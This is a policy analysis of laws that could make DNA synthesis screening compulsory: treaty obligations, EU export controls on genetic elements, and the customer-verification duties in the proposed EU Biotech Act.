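# Binding synthesis screening proposals in the EU and other jurisdictions

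## What synthesis screening is and what makes a rule on it binding

Nucleic acid synthesis makes DNA or RNA of a chosen sequence by chemical or enzymatic means, without copying it from an organism. Laboratories use synthetic nucleic acids to study genes and to develop vaccines, diagnostics and drugs. Many laboratories order them from a provider, a company or institution that makes synthetic nucleic acids and supplies them to others. The trade is routine and worldwide, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2025).

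Some sequences come from viruses, bacteria or toxins that governments control, and a person who cannot obtain the organism might try to order its genetic material instead. Synthesis screening guards against this by having the provider check the sequence (sequence screening) and the customer (customer screening) before supplying an order.

In most of the world, providers screen orders voluntarily. The European Union, New Zealand, China, Singapore and others have proposed rules or existing laws that bear on whether screening should remain a choice. These texts differ considerably in whom they address and how far they have progressed, and a headline about a country "regulating synthetic DNA" can refer to anything from a minister's remark to a legal duty with penalties.

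### From order to shipment

A researcher designs a DNA sequence on a computer, as a string of letters standing for the chemical units of DNA (nucleotides), and sends it to a provider along with their name, institution and delivery address. The provider therefore knows what was ordered and who ordered it before making the molecule and shipping it. *Emerging Technology*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues for screening on the grounds that the provider can stop a dangerous order before it ships and can report a suspicious customer.

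In sequence screening, the provider uses software to compare an order with known sequences and flag any stretch that resembles a sequence of concern, one that a rule or standard singles out because it could contribute to serious harm. Lawmakers who want to require screening must decide which sequences count, how short a stretch the software must examine, and who verifies the software. The answers have changed quickly. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) reported that the leading companies were screening orders of double-stranded DNA longer than 200 base pairs. A 2024 US framework also used stretches of 200 nucleotides and let providers use commercial, open-source or in-house software, according to *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). The policy that replaced it in November 2026 covers every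 order of 50 nucleotides or more and accepts only software verified by NIST, the US standards agency.

A match is not evidence of bad intent, since a laboratory working on a vaccine against a controlled virus may well need pieces of that virus. Some matches pose no known risk, which is why the 2024 framework let providers treat certain sequences as exempt. For the remaining matches, the provider tries to establish that the customer exists, works at the place given on the order form, and does research that would explain the request. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the preparedness office of the US health department, says that resellers, and customers who pass material on, should also verify each recipient of a sequence of concern, and that everyone in the chain should keep records of the transfer. The proposed EU Biotech Act also includes a customer check, a test of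 "legitimate need".

After that the provider can supply the order, ask for more information, refuse, or report the matter. Reporting requires someone to receive the report. The *Common Mechanism to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis*, a proposal that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, developed around 2018 and 2019, noted that many countries had no suitable authority for suppliers to contact. American suppliers could go to the FBI, but that was unusual. A government that makes reporting compulsory therefore has to create or designate an office to receive reports.

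### When the laboratory has its own machine

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA or RNA on site. No outside company receives an order, so the check described above cannot take place. Lawmakers can instead require the manufacturer to screen whoever buys the machine, and require that the machine screen each job before it runs. ASPR recommends both.

The new American policy makes both part of its purchasing conditions. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the synthesiser must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, though limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST checks.

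The policy covers only new machines, not those already in laboratories, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected in a Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them. Any law that places its duties on manufacturers at the point of sale will have the same limit, unless it also places a duty on the machines' owners. Monrad and colleagues (2026), writing for the non-profit Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, could not identify a single person who works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

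### The voluntary system

The oldest part of the present system is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), a trade body formed by several of the largest synthesis companies. Its members compare orders with a database of regulated pathogens and screen their customers under a common protocol, first published in 2009 and revised in 2017. The US health department first issued guidance in 2010. The UK's science department, DSIT, followed in October 2024 with *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which sets "baseline expectations" for providers, users and the makers of benchtop equipment. An international standard, ISO 20688-2, dates from March 2024 and covers the production and quality control of synthesised gene fragments, genes and genomes. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists it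 with the British guidance and the consortium's protocol. None of these binds a provider unless a separate law or contract makes it compulsory.

There does not appear to be a sound current figure for how much of the market screens, whether measured by capacity or by share of companies. People usually repeat 80%, which comes from NTI's Common Mechanism proposal. Citing the consortium's own 2017 protocol, the proposal put the consortium's members at approximately 80% of global commercial gene synthesis *capacity*. That figure is old, and it measures how large the member companies were, so it would hardly change if dozens of small providers screened nothing. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy from June 2026, also uses 80%, but as a target. It calls for more than 80% of *companies* selling synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

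The voluntary system also puts companies that screen carefully at a cost disadvantage, which is probably the best argument for making screening mandatory. Software can clear most orders, but people have to review the rest. NTI argued in the Common Mechanism proposal that as synthesis gets cheaper, this review takes up a growing share of the cost of filling an order. Competitors that screen less carefully can therefore charge less. The White House acknowledged this problem in the preamble to its 2026 policy. Major American synthesis companies, which already pay for screening and want their rivals to do the same, have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market.

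### The stages between an announcement and a duty

A binding rule is one that is in force and that its addressees are legally required to follow. Guidance, standards and conditions of funding do not meet this definition, however much weight they carry in practice. Most government texts on synthesis screening do not meet it either, because they are not yet in force.

| Stage | What exists | What a provider must do |
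|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | A government announces that it will act, or is thinking about it | Nothing |
| Draft text | Officials or legislators circulate possible wording | Nothing |
| Bill or formal proposal | A legislature has the text before it and may still change it | Nothing |
| Enabling power | A statute lets a government make detailed rules later | Nothing until the government makes them |
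| Adopted law | The legislature has passed the duties, but their start date lies ahead | Prepare |
| Rule in application | The start date has passed | Screen, or face whatever penalties the law sets |

The enabling power causes the most confusion, because a newly passed Act with "gene" or "biosecurity" in its title can look like a screening requirement before any provider has to screen. One example is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), which Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced in the US Senate on 29 January 2026. If it were enacted, the new legal duty would fall on the Secretary of Commerce, who would have to write regulations on synthesis security within a year, according to the summary site Congress Docket. A provider that screens nothing today could continue to screen nothing until those regulations took effect.

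The Secretary might also take longer than the year. The White House published its own screening policy 15 months after the deadline set by a presidential order. S. 3741 contains a fairly strong enabling power, because it would oblige the Secretary to act. Many enabling powers only permit a minister to make rules, so the minister can choose never to use them. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill contains an enabling power, so it matters both how far the bill has progressed and how little it would require of providers on the day it passed.

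Some statutes would never create a duty. *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, the House Science Committee's summary of another American bill, H.R. 3029, describes the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation" by supporting voluntary standards.

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state from its start date. An EU directive must first be turned into national law, so providers in one member state may come under the duty to screen well before providers in another. Either kind of law can start to apply years after it is adopted.

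A rule in the last row of the table does not guarantee much either if nobody checks compliance. The Scientist's opinion piece *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* compares a regulation without auditing or consequences to a voluntary guideline with a government name tag. That seems right, so inspection powers and penalties deserve as much attention as the wording of the duty.

### Four kinds of law that can carry a rule

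The most direct way to make screening binding is to pass a law that explicitly requires providers to screen, defines what screening involves, and sets penalties. The proposed EU Biotech Act does this for a list of what it calls "biotechnology products of concern". Such laws are slow to write because legislators have to settle technical questions that scientists still dispute, and a list fixed in statute quickly becomes outdated unless someone has the power to amend it.

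A government that is already rewriting its biotechnology law can add a clause on synthesis, as New Zealand has done. The bill already has a place in the parliamentary timetable and comes with a regulator. But such laws mainly concern genetically modified organisms, so the clause may be short and leave the substance to later rules. It also passes or fails with the larger bill, so disputes unrelated to screening can block it.

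Pathogen control law, which is older, governs who may hold, use or transfer dangerous organisms and toxins, usually by listing them and requiring a licence. Such a law may cover a piece of synthetic DNA if its definitions include genetic material, but not if they are limited to living organisms.

Export control law also uses lists. A seller needs a licence to send a listed item abroad, but usually not to sell it within the same country. Some of these lists already include certain genetic material.

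Pathogen and export controls are weak substitutes for a screening law because they only forbid supplying or exporting a listed item without permission. A screening duty prescribes a procedure for every order, including the great majority that are harmless. A provider under export control has good reason to check what it ships, since ignorance may be a poor defence, but the law need not specify how to check, what to ask the customer, or what records to keep. These older laws still matter to screening because the consortium's members took their lists largely from them: NTI's Common Mechanism proposal names the US Select Agent List, which comes from American pathogen law, and the list of the Australia Group, a set of governments that coordinate their export controls.

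Governments can also restrict where the recipients of their funding buy synthetic nucleic acids. Such a condition does not bind providers, who remain free to decline the business, but it can still be forceful. Under the new American policy, a grant recipient that commits a violation can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American conditions on market access could lead providers in other countries to adopt screening for commercial reasons, without any treaty.

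### The United States and the United Kingdom

No national law currently requires every provider in the United States or the United Kingdom to screen. In the United States, the White House policy of 5 November 2026 binds only recipients of federal life-science funding, who must buy from certified suppliers once it takes full effect in October 2027. S. 3741 and a House bill, H.R. 10197, would go further, but NTI was still urging Congress on 12 November to merge and pass them. The United Kingdom has guidance from 2024, and ministers promised in the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), an implementation report of 14 July, to decide within a year whether to put that guidance on a "statutory footing". The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg report from August, says ministers were considering amending existing laws, but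 no bill had appeared by November.

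## Treaties and export controls that already cover some synthetic DNA

Synthetic DNA can be regulated even in a country that has no screening law. Two international instruments oblige governments to prevent the spread of biological weapons, and governments with a synthesis industry have met part of that obligation through export controls that cover genetic material. In the EU, these controls are already binding and apply to DNA that a provider makes to order.

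### What the treaties require of governments

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its member states from developing, making or keeping biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification. Article III prohibits them from transferring such agents to anyone, directly or indirectly. Article IV requires each state to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent their development, production and acquisition on its own territory.

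The treaty text leaves the choice of measures to each state, but members meet periodically at review conferences to agree on how to interpret it. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, a 2026 book chapter by Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, members have named effective national export controls as an appropriate way to carry out Article III, and legislation, including criminal law, as a way to carry out Article IV.

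UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is more specific and applies to all states. It requires them to have laws that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring or transferring biological weapons. They must also set up domestic controls over related materials, including measures to account for and secure them, border controls and export controls. The resolution encourages states to draw up control lists but does not require them to.

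Neither instrument places a duty on a provider, so both matter to synthesis screening mainly as a reason for governments to act.

### Whether the Convention requires screening

Alexanian, Millett, Berman and Heron argue that screening follows from commitments states have already made. Alexanian and Millett work for IBBIS, a Geneva organisation that distributes a free screening tool. Berman is at the Asia Centre for Health Security in Singapore, and Heron is at Oxford.

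The Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes a virus built from ordered DNA. Article IV requires states to prevent misuse, but under Article X they must also avoid hampering peaceful biology. The law prohibits a use of the material, and a customer planning a weapon is unlikely to admit it. States therefore need a proxy for intent, and screening provides one by checking what was ordered and who ordered it. Alexanian and colleagues argue that without screening, a state either lets every order through unexamined, which is inconsistent with Article IV, or treats every order as suspect, which is inconsistent with Article X. They conclude that states "should require screening" for both exports and domestic supply.

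They recommend that the Convention's members agree explicitly that screening requirements are consistent with the treaty. They also recommend that members create a forum, possibly a working group under the Convention, where governments, companies and scientists develop good practice, and that members apply the same rules to synthetic nucleic acids at home as they do across borders.

The argument shows that the Convention permits compulsory screening, but not quite that the Convention requires it. The first recommendation is only that states call screening consistent with the treaty, and Alexanian and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement among the members has yet addressed screening specifically. The choice they offer is also too stark, because a government could license the possession of dangerous sequences, punish misuse and let companies check orders voluntarily, and it would still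 have taken measures of some kind. Germany took roughly this position at the 2011 review conference, where it described the industry's voluntary screening and concluded that its existing law on genetic engineering was enough to deter weapon makers.

State practice can help settle what a treaty means, but the practice collected in the chapter is mostly controls on transferring genetic material. Very little of it requires companies to screen.

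On a narrower reading of Article I, material with any peaceful use falls outside the ban, and Article IV gives no reason to restrict it. Alexanian and colleagues reject this reading because states in practice weigh the benefits of risky research against its dangers and regulate accordingly. They are probably right, since the narrow reading would also make ordinary export controls on pathogens hard to justify.

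A government with no controls on synthetic DNA that could be used in a weapon would therefore struggle to show that it complies with the Convention, but it can choose a control other than screening. Even the declaration that Alexanian and colleagues drafted for the next review conference only "calls upon" states to require suppliers to screen.

### The Australia Group's control of genetic elements

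The Australia Group cannot make law, so its member governments write the lists they agree on into their own export rules. The group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026), dated 27 March, has 57 entries for viruses, 22 for bacteria, 22 for toxins and two for fungi. It also covers any "genetic element" that codes for certain features of these organisms and toxins.

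The control covers any gene specific to a listed virus. A gene from a listed bacterium or fungus is covered only if it is specific to that organism and either is a significant hazard to human, animal or plant health or could make another organism better able to cause disease. The control also covers sequences that code for a listed toxin or one of its subunits. A technical note includes material "chemically synthesized in whole or in part", so DNA made to order is covered.

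The clause sets no minimum sequence length. Screening policies usually apply from a set number of nucleotides, such as 50 in the new American policy. This control depends instead on what the sequence codes for, so applying it takes more biological judgement.

Alexanian and colleagues reviewed the export rules of every country where they knew of a synthesis company and found that all of them control nucleic acids. Most, including Singapore, use nearly the same wording as the Australia Group, while China lists genetic elements associated with the pathogenicity of listed microorganisms. Coverage is less complete elsewhere. A 2022 review of Resolution 1540 found that 40% of UN members had an export control list for biological materials, and some of those lists may not include genetic elements.

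### How the EU makes the controls binding

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) turns the Australia Group's list into binding EU law. Its Annex I lists dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and includes genetic elements under entry 1C353.

Article 3 requires a licence to export anything in Annex I from the EU's customs territory. The duty falls on the exporter, normally the company that holds the contract with the foreign customer and decides to send the goods. A listed sequence needs a licence even if the exporter suspects nothing and the recipient is a respected vaccine institute abroad.

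The provider applies to the authority of the member state where it is established. It must give complete information about the end-user, the destination country and the intended use, and an individual licence normally also requires an end-use statement. An individual licence covers one end-user or recipient, while a global licence can cover several customers and countries. General licences already exist for some items and destinations, and any exporter that meets their conditions may use them.

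National authorities, not the Commission, decide whether to grant an export licence. They take into account international commitments, sanctions, foreign and security policy, and the risk that someone will divert the goods. They must also check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical export and, if so, consult that state. They may still grant the licence, but they must then explain the decision to the other member states and the Commission. National law or practice sets the time limit for a decision, so waiting times can differ between member states.

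Exporting a sequence not listed in Annex I can also require a licence. If the authority tells a provider that an export may be intended for a biological weapon, the provider must obtain a licence. If the provider is aware of such a purpose, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require one. Member states may also require a licence whenever the exporter has grounds to suspect such a purpose. The Flemish and Walloon governments in Belgium have done so, according to a notice of national measures in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

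The Commission amends Annex I by delegated act, usually once a year, to follow the Australia Group and similar bodies. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists no change to the entry on genetic elements. The latest update took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the customs software company AEB. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the update reflects decisions the international groups took in 2025, so the Australia Group's March 2026 revisions are probably not in EU law yet.

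### Why exporters have to look at sequences

None of these articles requires providers to screen orders. But to know whether Annex I covers an order, a provider has to find out whether the sequence contains a gene from a listed organism and whether that gene is specific to the organism or shared with harmless relatives. If the organism is a bacterium or fungus, the provider also has to judge whether the gene is dangerous. In practice, that means screening the sequence. Alexanian and colleagues make the same point, and add that the provider must collect enough customer data to know whether the order is crossing a border.

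Export law and synthesis screening have been linked since at least 2010, when the US health department issued screening guidance designed to help companies comply with the US export control list and the Select Agent rules.

Like export controls generally, the regulation does not specify a method of checking, and most governments have issued no guidance on it, according to Alexanian and colleagues. Export law also gives the provider little reason to ask what the customer wants a sequence for if it is unlisted and nothing looks suspicious. For a listed sequence, the authority judges the customer's purpose, relying largely on information from the provider.

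In a recital, the European Parliament and Council mention "transaction-screening measures" as part of a company's internal compliance programme. The term means assessing the risks of any sale, whether of machine tools or viral genes, and does not refer specifically to synthesis screening. Under the regulation, only exporters that use global licences must have such a programme, and the authority can waive the requirement even for them.

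### Sales that need no export licence

The regulation follows goods out of the EU, and much of the trade in synthetic DNA never leaves.

| What happens to a listed genetic element | Does the regulation require a licence? |
|---|---|
| A provider in the EU sends it to a customer outside the EU | Yes |
| A provider sends it to a customer in another member state | Only if Annex IV also lists it, or if national law requires a licence because its known final destination is outside the EU |
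| A provider supplies a customer in the same member state | No |
| A laboratory in the EU buys it from a provider abroad | No, though the exporting country may require one |
| A laboratory makes it on its own benchtop synthesiser | No |

Suppose a Belgian provider receives orders for the same viral gene from a company in Brazil and a university in Ghent. It needs a licence for the Brazilian order, but the regulation does not require one for the Ghent order, even though the provider may know no more about one customer than the other.

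The EU deliberately lets dual-use items move freely between member states, and the European Parliament and Council describe common export controls as a precondition for this. The exceptions are items listed in Annex IV, which need a licence even between member states. An item listed in Annex I is not automatically in Annex IV. A seller sending an Annex I item to another member state must at least state on the invoice or other commercial documents that controls apply if the item leaves the EU. This tells the buyer about controls on later exports but does not require anyone to check the buyer.

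Domestic pathogen laws could cover these sales, but most name whole organisms and do not mention nucleic acids. Alexanian and colleagues call this difference from export controls unjustified, since someone can misuse synthetic DNA just as easily without sending it abroad. A few member states, including Denmark, Hungary and France, have extended their domestic rules to genetic material, so coverage depends on where in the EU the provider is.

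### Export control as a vehicle for screening

States could close the gap by building on export controls instead of writing a new kind of law. Alexanian and colleagues propose that states copy the export wording on genetic elements into their rules on domestic transfers. They consider this an intermediate step and think states should ideally also control biological functions of concern, because lists of named pathogens have well-documented shortcomings.

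The Commission has been looking for ways to extend Annex I beyond what the international groups can agree. A January 2024 White Paper called for a way to list items that some members of those groups had supported and others had blocked, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list*. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* reports that the 2025 update was the first to include items without such agreement. The Commission might one day use the same route for genetic material, but that would lengthen the list of exports that need a licence without creating a duty to screen. The Commission is also evaluating the whole regulation, and its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* ran from 23 July to 15 October 2026. The regulation's stated aims are broad, such as preventing dangerous exports and reducing paperwork for businesses.

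There is a reasonable case for using the export control system. It already operates in every member state, with licensing authorities and penalties, and the Commission can update the lists without a new act of Parliament and Council. Providers that sell abroad already have to classify what they ship. Many of them already screen all their orders, as Alexanian and colleagues point out, so a rule covering domestic orders would add little to their work.

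The case against seems stronger. The EU adopted the regulation under its powers over external trade, which are an awkward basis for governing domestic sales. Adding genetic elements to Annex IV would cover trade between member states but not sales within one. Licensing is also slow, and many requests for listed sequences come from legitimate researchers. Officials would have to decide on orders that a provider could often clear after a few questions.

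Export control also acts after synthesis, which RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* identifies as the critical point of control because it turns a digital design into physical material. A licence requirement applies at the border, and only to orders that cross it.

Iran told a 2015 meeting of the Convention that scientific developments must not become a pretext for limiting trade. The Non-Aligned Movement, speaking for 127 member states, accepted that synthetic biology needs regulation but insisted that regulation must not hold back developing countries. A government can answer these objections more easily if its screening rule treats domestic and foreign customers alike.

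The Commission has proposed regulating screening through a separate law, the Biotech Act. It would cover supply inside the EU and operate alongside the dual-use regulation, with a rule so that providers would not have to report the same matter twice.

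## Products and customer checks under the proposed EU Biotech Act

The European Commission published its proposal for a European Biotech Act, COM(2025) 1022, on 16 December 2025. Most of the act is about helping the industry grow. The European Parliament's official summary, *European Biotech Act*, lists seven specific objectives, only one of which concerns preventing misuse and strengthening biodefence. Under the rules on dangerous products in Chapter VIII of the Commission's original text, sellers of certain listed products must find out who the customer is and what they want the product for, and may supply only customers with a legitimate need.

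The act is not in force, and Parliament and the Council can change the Commission's wording before they adopt it. As a regulation, it would apply directly in member states.

The Commission defends these rules partly on economic grounds. In recital 87, it argues that member states' diverging requirements raise costs, especially for companies that already have strong security systems, and might distort competition. Careful providers have long made a similar complaint about the voluntary system.

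### What the terms cover

A biotechnology product of concern is a good, service or technology, including software, that has significant potential for biological misuse and is listed in Annex I. The definition can cover genes made to order as well as products that are not DNA. The duties in Articles 43 and 44 do not apply to a dangerous product that is missing from the annex.

"Making available" means any supply, paid or free. It covers a company that sells a listed gene and a professor who sends one to a colleague abroad free of charge.

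The definition of legitimate need has three parts. The purpose must be legitimate and peaceful, such as experimentation, production, preservation or destruction. The customer must be a legitimate member of the scientific community or a legitimate enterprise. The need must also be consistent with applicable treaties, laws, standards and oversight. Article 2 separately defines "legitimate" as acting in good faith, within the law, and in the ordinary course of "recognised professional, research or commercial activities".

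The word "recognised" will probably cause disputes. An honest, law-abiding biologist who works in a community laboratory rather than for a university or company may struggle to show that anyone recognises the activity. The act does not expressly exclude such people, but it requires the seller to ask for an institutional or corporate affiliation and does not explain what to do if the customer has none.

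Most of the duties fall on "economic operators", a term Article 2 does not define. A commercial synthesis company clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a university facility that makes DNA for outside groups at cost price does. This gap matters less because Article 44 extends the same duties to people who are not economic operators.

The act's scope is also slightly unclear, though one clarifying sentence would fix this. Article 1 applies the act to *health* biotechnology, so a company that orders DNA to develop industrial enzymes might claim that its orders are not covered. The claim would probably fail, because Article 1 separately lists preventing the misuse of "biotechnologies", without the word "health", and the definition of a product of concern is not limited to health either.

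### Annex I and how the Commission could change it

Annex I determines which sales the rules would cover. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, describes it as a list of sensitive technologies and synthetic sequences. The annex groups items into categories, which can have thresholds for inclusion and exclude certain items. It also defines the sequences of concern that benchtop synthesisers would have to screen for.

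For synthetic DNA, the thresholds may matter as much as which organisms are listed. Providers that RAND interviewed worried about the minimum sequence length a law would cover. They expected a shorter minimum to cause more flagged orders and delays, particularly for diagnostic products. A longer minimum would flag fewer orders but leave more material outside the rules.

Article 44 does not apply to an order that falls outside the annex, so the provider need not ask who the customer is, assess their need or record the sale. The consortium's members already screen customers under their common protocol, so on this point the act may require less than they do voluntarily.

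Article 43 lets the Commission amend Annex I by delegated act, without going through the full legislative procedure. It could:

- add, remove or modify categories of products
- set or adjust thresholds and exclusions
- specify technical parameters

The Commission can change the list in response to new scientific evidence, new biosafety or biosecurity risks, or patterns of misuse, and must also consider developments in international forums. It must first consult experts, including some from the member states. Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as the national experts and can normally block a delegated act. A new Advisory Group on Biosecurity, with up to 25 independent experts, would advise the Commission on whether the list needs updating.

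This power is wide enough for the Commission to add a single virus or a whole category, such as a type of software, and so cover sellers who have never dealt with biosecurity rules. The only clear limit on subject matter is the definition in Article 2, which requires significant potential for misuse. Some legislators may feel that they are being asked to approve duties without knowing whom the Commission will later apply them to.

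Letting the Commission amend Annex I still seems right, because a fixed list quickly goes out of date. A more practical worry is that the Commission might update the annex too little, since Article 43 permits updates but sets no timetable for them. The dual-use list follows the Australia Group and similar bodies, whereas the Commission need only consider such bodies' work when it amends Annex I.

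An amendment to the list would affect all the duties at once. If the Commission added a virus, a provider could have to verify a customer of ten years for the first time.

### Articles 43 and 44 step by step

Under the basic rule in Article 43, a listed product may go only to a person with a legitimate need for it. The rule covers use as well as supply, so a researcher who holds a listed gene without a legitimate need would break it. It also covers supply to customers outside the EU, for which the provider may need an export licence as well.

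Article 44 turns this into a procedure for sellers, including those that sell through online marketplaces. For each transaction, the seller must verify proof of the customer's identity, record the transaction and the quantity ordered, and assess whether the customer has a legitimate need. Before the sale goes ahead, it must request:

- proof of the person's identity
- their institutional or corporate affiliation
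- documents showing that the institution or company is genuine, such as an address and registration number, plus any authorisations or biosafety approvals that the intended work calls for
- information on the intended use

Under Article 44, the seller must then assess the information it has received, considering all relevant circumstances. These include whether the customer can demonstrate a need for the product and whether the intended use is legitimate. They also include the customer's background, credentials such as publications or a track record in a related field, and evidence of suitable facilities, skills and biosafety arrangements.

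The customer's compliance history also counts, including past incidents and refused orders with this seller and, "where available", with others. Article 44 does not require a seller that refuses an order to tell other sellers, so a seller may know only its own history with the customer.

None of these factors has a set weight, and the list applies only "as applicable". This flexibility protects newcomers, since a young group leader with two publications can still have a legitimate need. It also means two careful providers could disagree about the same file.

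Article 43 forbids sales to customers who have no legitimate need for the product. Article 44 requires sellers to refuse suspicious transactions, where they have reasonable grounds to doubt the legitimacy of the customer's intentions, and to report them to a national contact point. An order can fail the first test without being suspicious. For example, an amateur might honestly explain why they want a listed gene but have nowhere safe to keep it. The seller must refuse the order because the need is not legitimate, but does not appear to have to report it, because there is no reason to doubt the amateur's intentions.

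Sellers must keep records of these transactions for three years and give them to the authorities on request. By comparison, the EU's rules on explosives precursors (chemicals with ordinary uses that can also be used to make bombs) require sellers to keep records for at least 18 months, according to RAND's account of how France applies them.

The last paragraph of Article 44 applies the same rules "by analogy" to people who are not economic operators. Most of them would be scientists, who routinely share DNA. A laboratory that sends a listed gene to a partner university would have to verify the recipient, assess their need and keep a record, just as a company would. The only exception is for supply to a person employed by the same legal entity. This may not cover a doctoral student on a stipend, who is often not an employee, or a doctor at a teaching hospital that is legally separate from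 the university. The Commission presumably did not intend to make professors verify their own students' identities, and guidance could quickly clarify this.

Article 43 covers supply to customers outside the EU, but the checks in Article 44 apply to sellers that make products available "on the Union market". Read literally, the proposal bars exporters from supplying foreign customers who lack a legitimate need, but no article sets out how to check for one. Most providers would presumably use the same procedure for all customers.

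Resale is the other weak point. Some providers RAND interviewed knew their customer might not be the final user and wanted guidance on who in the supply chain is responsible for screening. Article 44 requires each seller to check its own customer. If a distributor buys a listed gene and resells it to a laboratory, the original provider must check the distributor, and the distributor must check the laboratory. The original provider has no express duty to check anyone beyond the distributor.

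### An order from a university group

Suppose a university group wants to test a diagnostic method using a gene from a virus that Annex I covers. It orders the gene from a synthesis company it has never used before, based in another member state.

The company first has to recognise that the gene is a listed product. It then asks the group leader for proof of identity, confirmation that they work at the university, the university's registration details, any biosafety approval the work requires, and a description of the project. Because the group is a new customer, the company relies more on its publications and its laboratory's approvals. If the information is consistent, the company supplies the gene and keeps a record of the sale and the quantity for three years.

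If the group cannot show that its laboratory is suitable, the company should decline the order or ask for more information. If the group leader's story changes and the university has never heard of the project, the transaction is probably suspicious, and the company should refuse and report it.

A year later the group runs out and orders the same gene again, in a similar amount. Article 44 exempts customers the seller has verified within the past five years, provided that the new transaction "does not significantly deviate in nature or scale" from earlier ones. This order seems to qualify.

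| Step | First order | Repeat order a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that the gene is listed | Necessary, though no article expressly says so | Necessary again |
| Request identity, affiliation, documents and intended use | Yes | No, if the order is similar |
| Assess legitimate need | Yes | Unclear |
| Record the transaction | Yes, and keep the record for three years | Yes, as a new record |

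The third row is uncertain because of how the exemption is drafted. It waives "the first subparagraph" and sits in paragraph 2, whose first subparagraph lists the information to request. The duties to verify identity and assess need "for each transaction" are in paragraph 1. On a strict reading, the company no longer has to ask for the documents but must still verify identity and assess need on every order, presumably from its files. However, the exemption also preserves the duty to record transactions, which is in paragraph 1 too. The drafters would have had no reason to preserve that duty unless they thought the exemption covered paragraph 1, so they probably meant to waive the whole check and keep only the record.

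The exemption also leaves other cases to judgement. If the group orders a gene from a different listed virus, or fifty times as much of the same one, the company should repeat the check. An order for a different gene from the same virus is harder to classify. It is also unclear who counts as "the same customer". If the group leader leaves and a new researcher orders through the same university account, the company may treat the university as the customer and skip the check, or treat the researcher as the customer and repeat it. Repeating it is safer, since proof of identity is meant to establish who the person is.

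The exemption depends on a verification that this company carried out, so if the group switches to a cheaper supplier, the new supplier has to do its own verification from the start.

The time limits are also mismatched. A verification can support repeat orders for five years, but the company has to keep transaction records for only three. In the fourth year, it could lawfully rely on a check without the record of the transaction that prompted it, and an inspector would have difficulty confirming that the check took place. The act could avoid this by requiring the company to keep a record of the verification for as long as it relies on it.

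### Whether providers must screen every sequence

The customer checks start when an order is for a listed product, but Articles 43 and 44 do not specify how a provider should identify such orders. Neither article requires the provider to compare every order with a list of sequences.

There is a good argument that the proposed act implicitly requires providers to screen sequences. Article 43 restricts the supply of listed products and makes no exception for a provider that did not know what it was selling. A provider can only tell whether a gene comes from a listed virus by examining its sequence. Member states could fine a provider for a negligent breach as well as a deliberate one, and a provider that never checked would find it hard to deny negligence. The act also requires procedures to detect suspicious transactions. Under its definition, only a transaction in a listed product can be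 suspicious, so those procedures have to begin by identifying the listed products.

A lawyer for a provider could answer that if the Commission had wanted providers to screen sequences, it would have said so, as it did for benchtop synthesisers in the next article. Article 45 requires those machines to contain a mechanism to screen for sequences of concern. The proposal has no similar requirement for companies that make DNA to order. Its audit provisions refer to "screening mechanisms for legitimate need", which means customer screening, and do not mention sequences.

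The argument for an implied duty is stronger, since a provider that ignored sequences could not reliably obey Article 43. Export controls already have the same effect. Still, Articles 43 and 44 cover sequence screening only by implication, which is less than people often assume. RAND describes the proposal as mandatory screening and lists sequence screening among providers' duties. It also describes universities keeping registers of sequences of concern and buying only from compliant providers. These are features of RAND's own design for a mandatory system, and the two articles put no such duties on universities as customers.

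An implied duty to screen sequences would be harder to enforce than an express one. If the act expressly required screening, an inspector could act against a provider simply for lacking a screening system. Under the Commission's text, the clearest breach is supplying a listed gene without the proper checks, and someone has to discover that sale. An inspector could still rely on the general duty to have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions, but would then have to argue that "appropriate, reasonable and proportionate" procedures include sequence screening.

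The articles also do not specify a screening method, how accurate the software must be, how often the provider must update its database, or who should test either. A provider might even claim that it is allowed to screen by asking customers whether their sequence is listed. No article rules this out, but it would be a poor safeguard because a customer with bad intentions would have no reason to answer truthfully.

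Screening errors also weaken record-keeping. Article 44's three-year rule covers transactions in listed products. If a provider's software wrongly clears an order, the provider will treat it as unlisted and need not keep a record. An auditor could see how the provider handled the orders it caught, but might have little evidence about the ones it missed.

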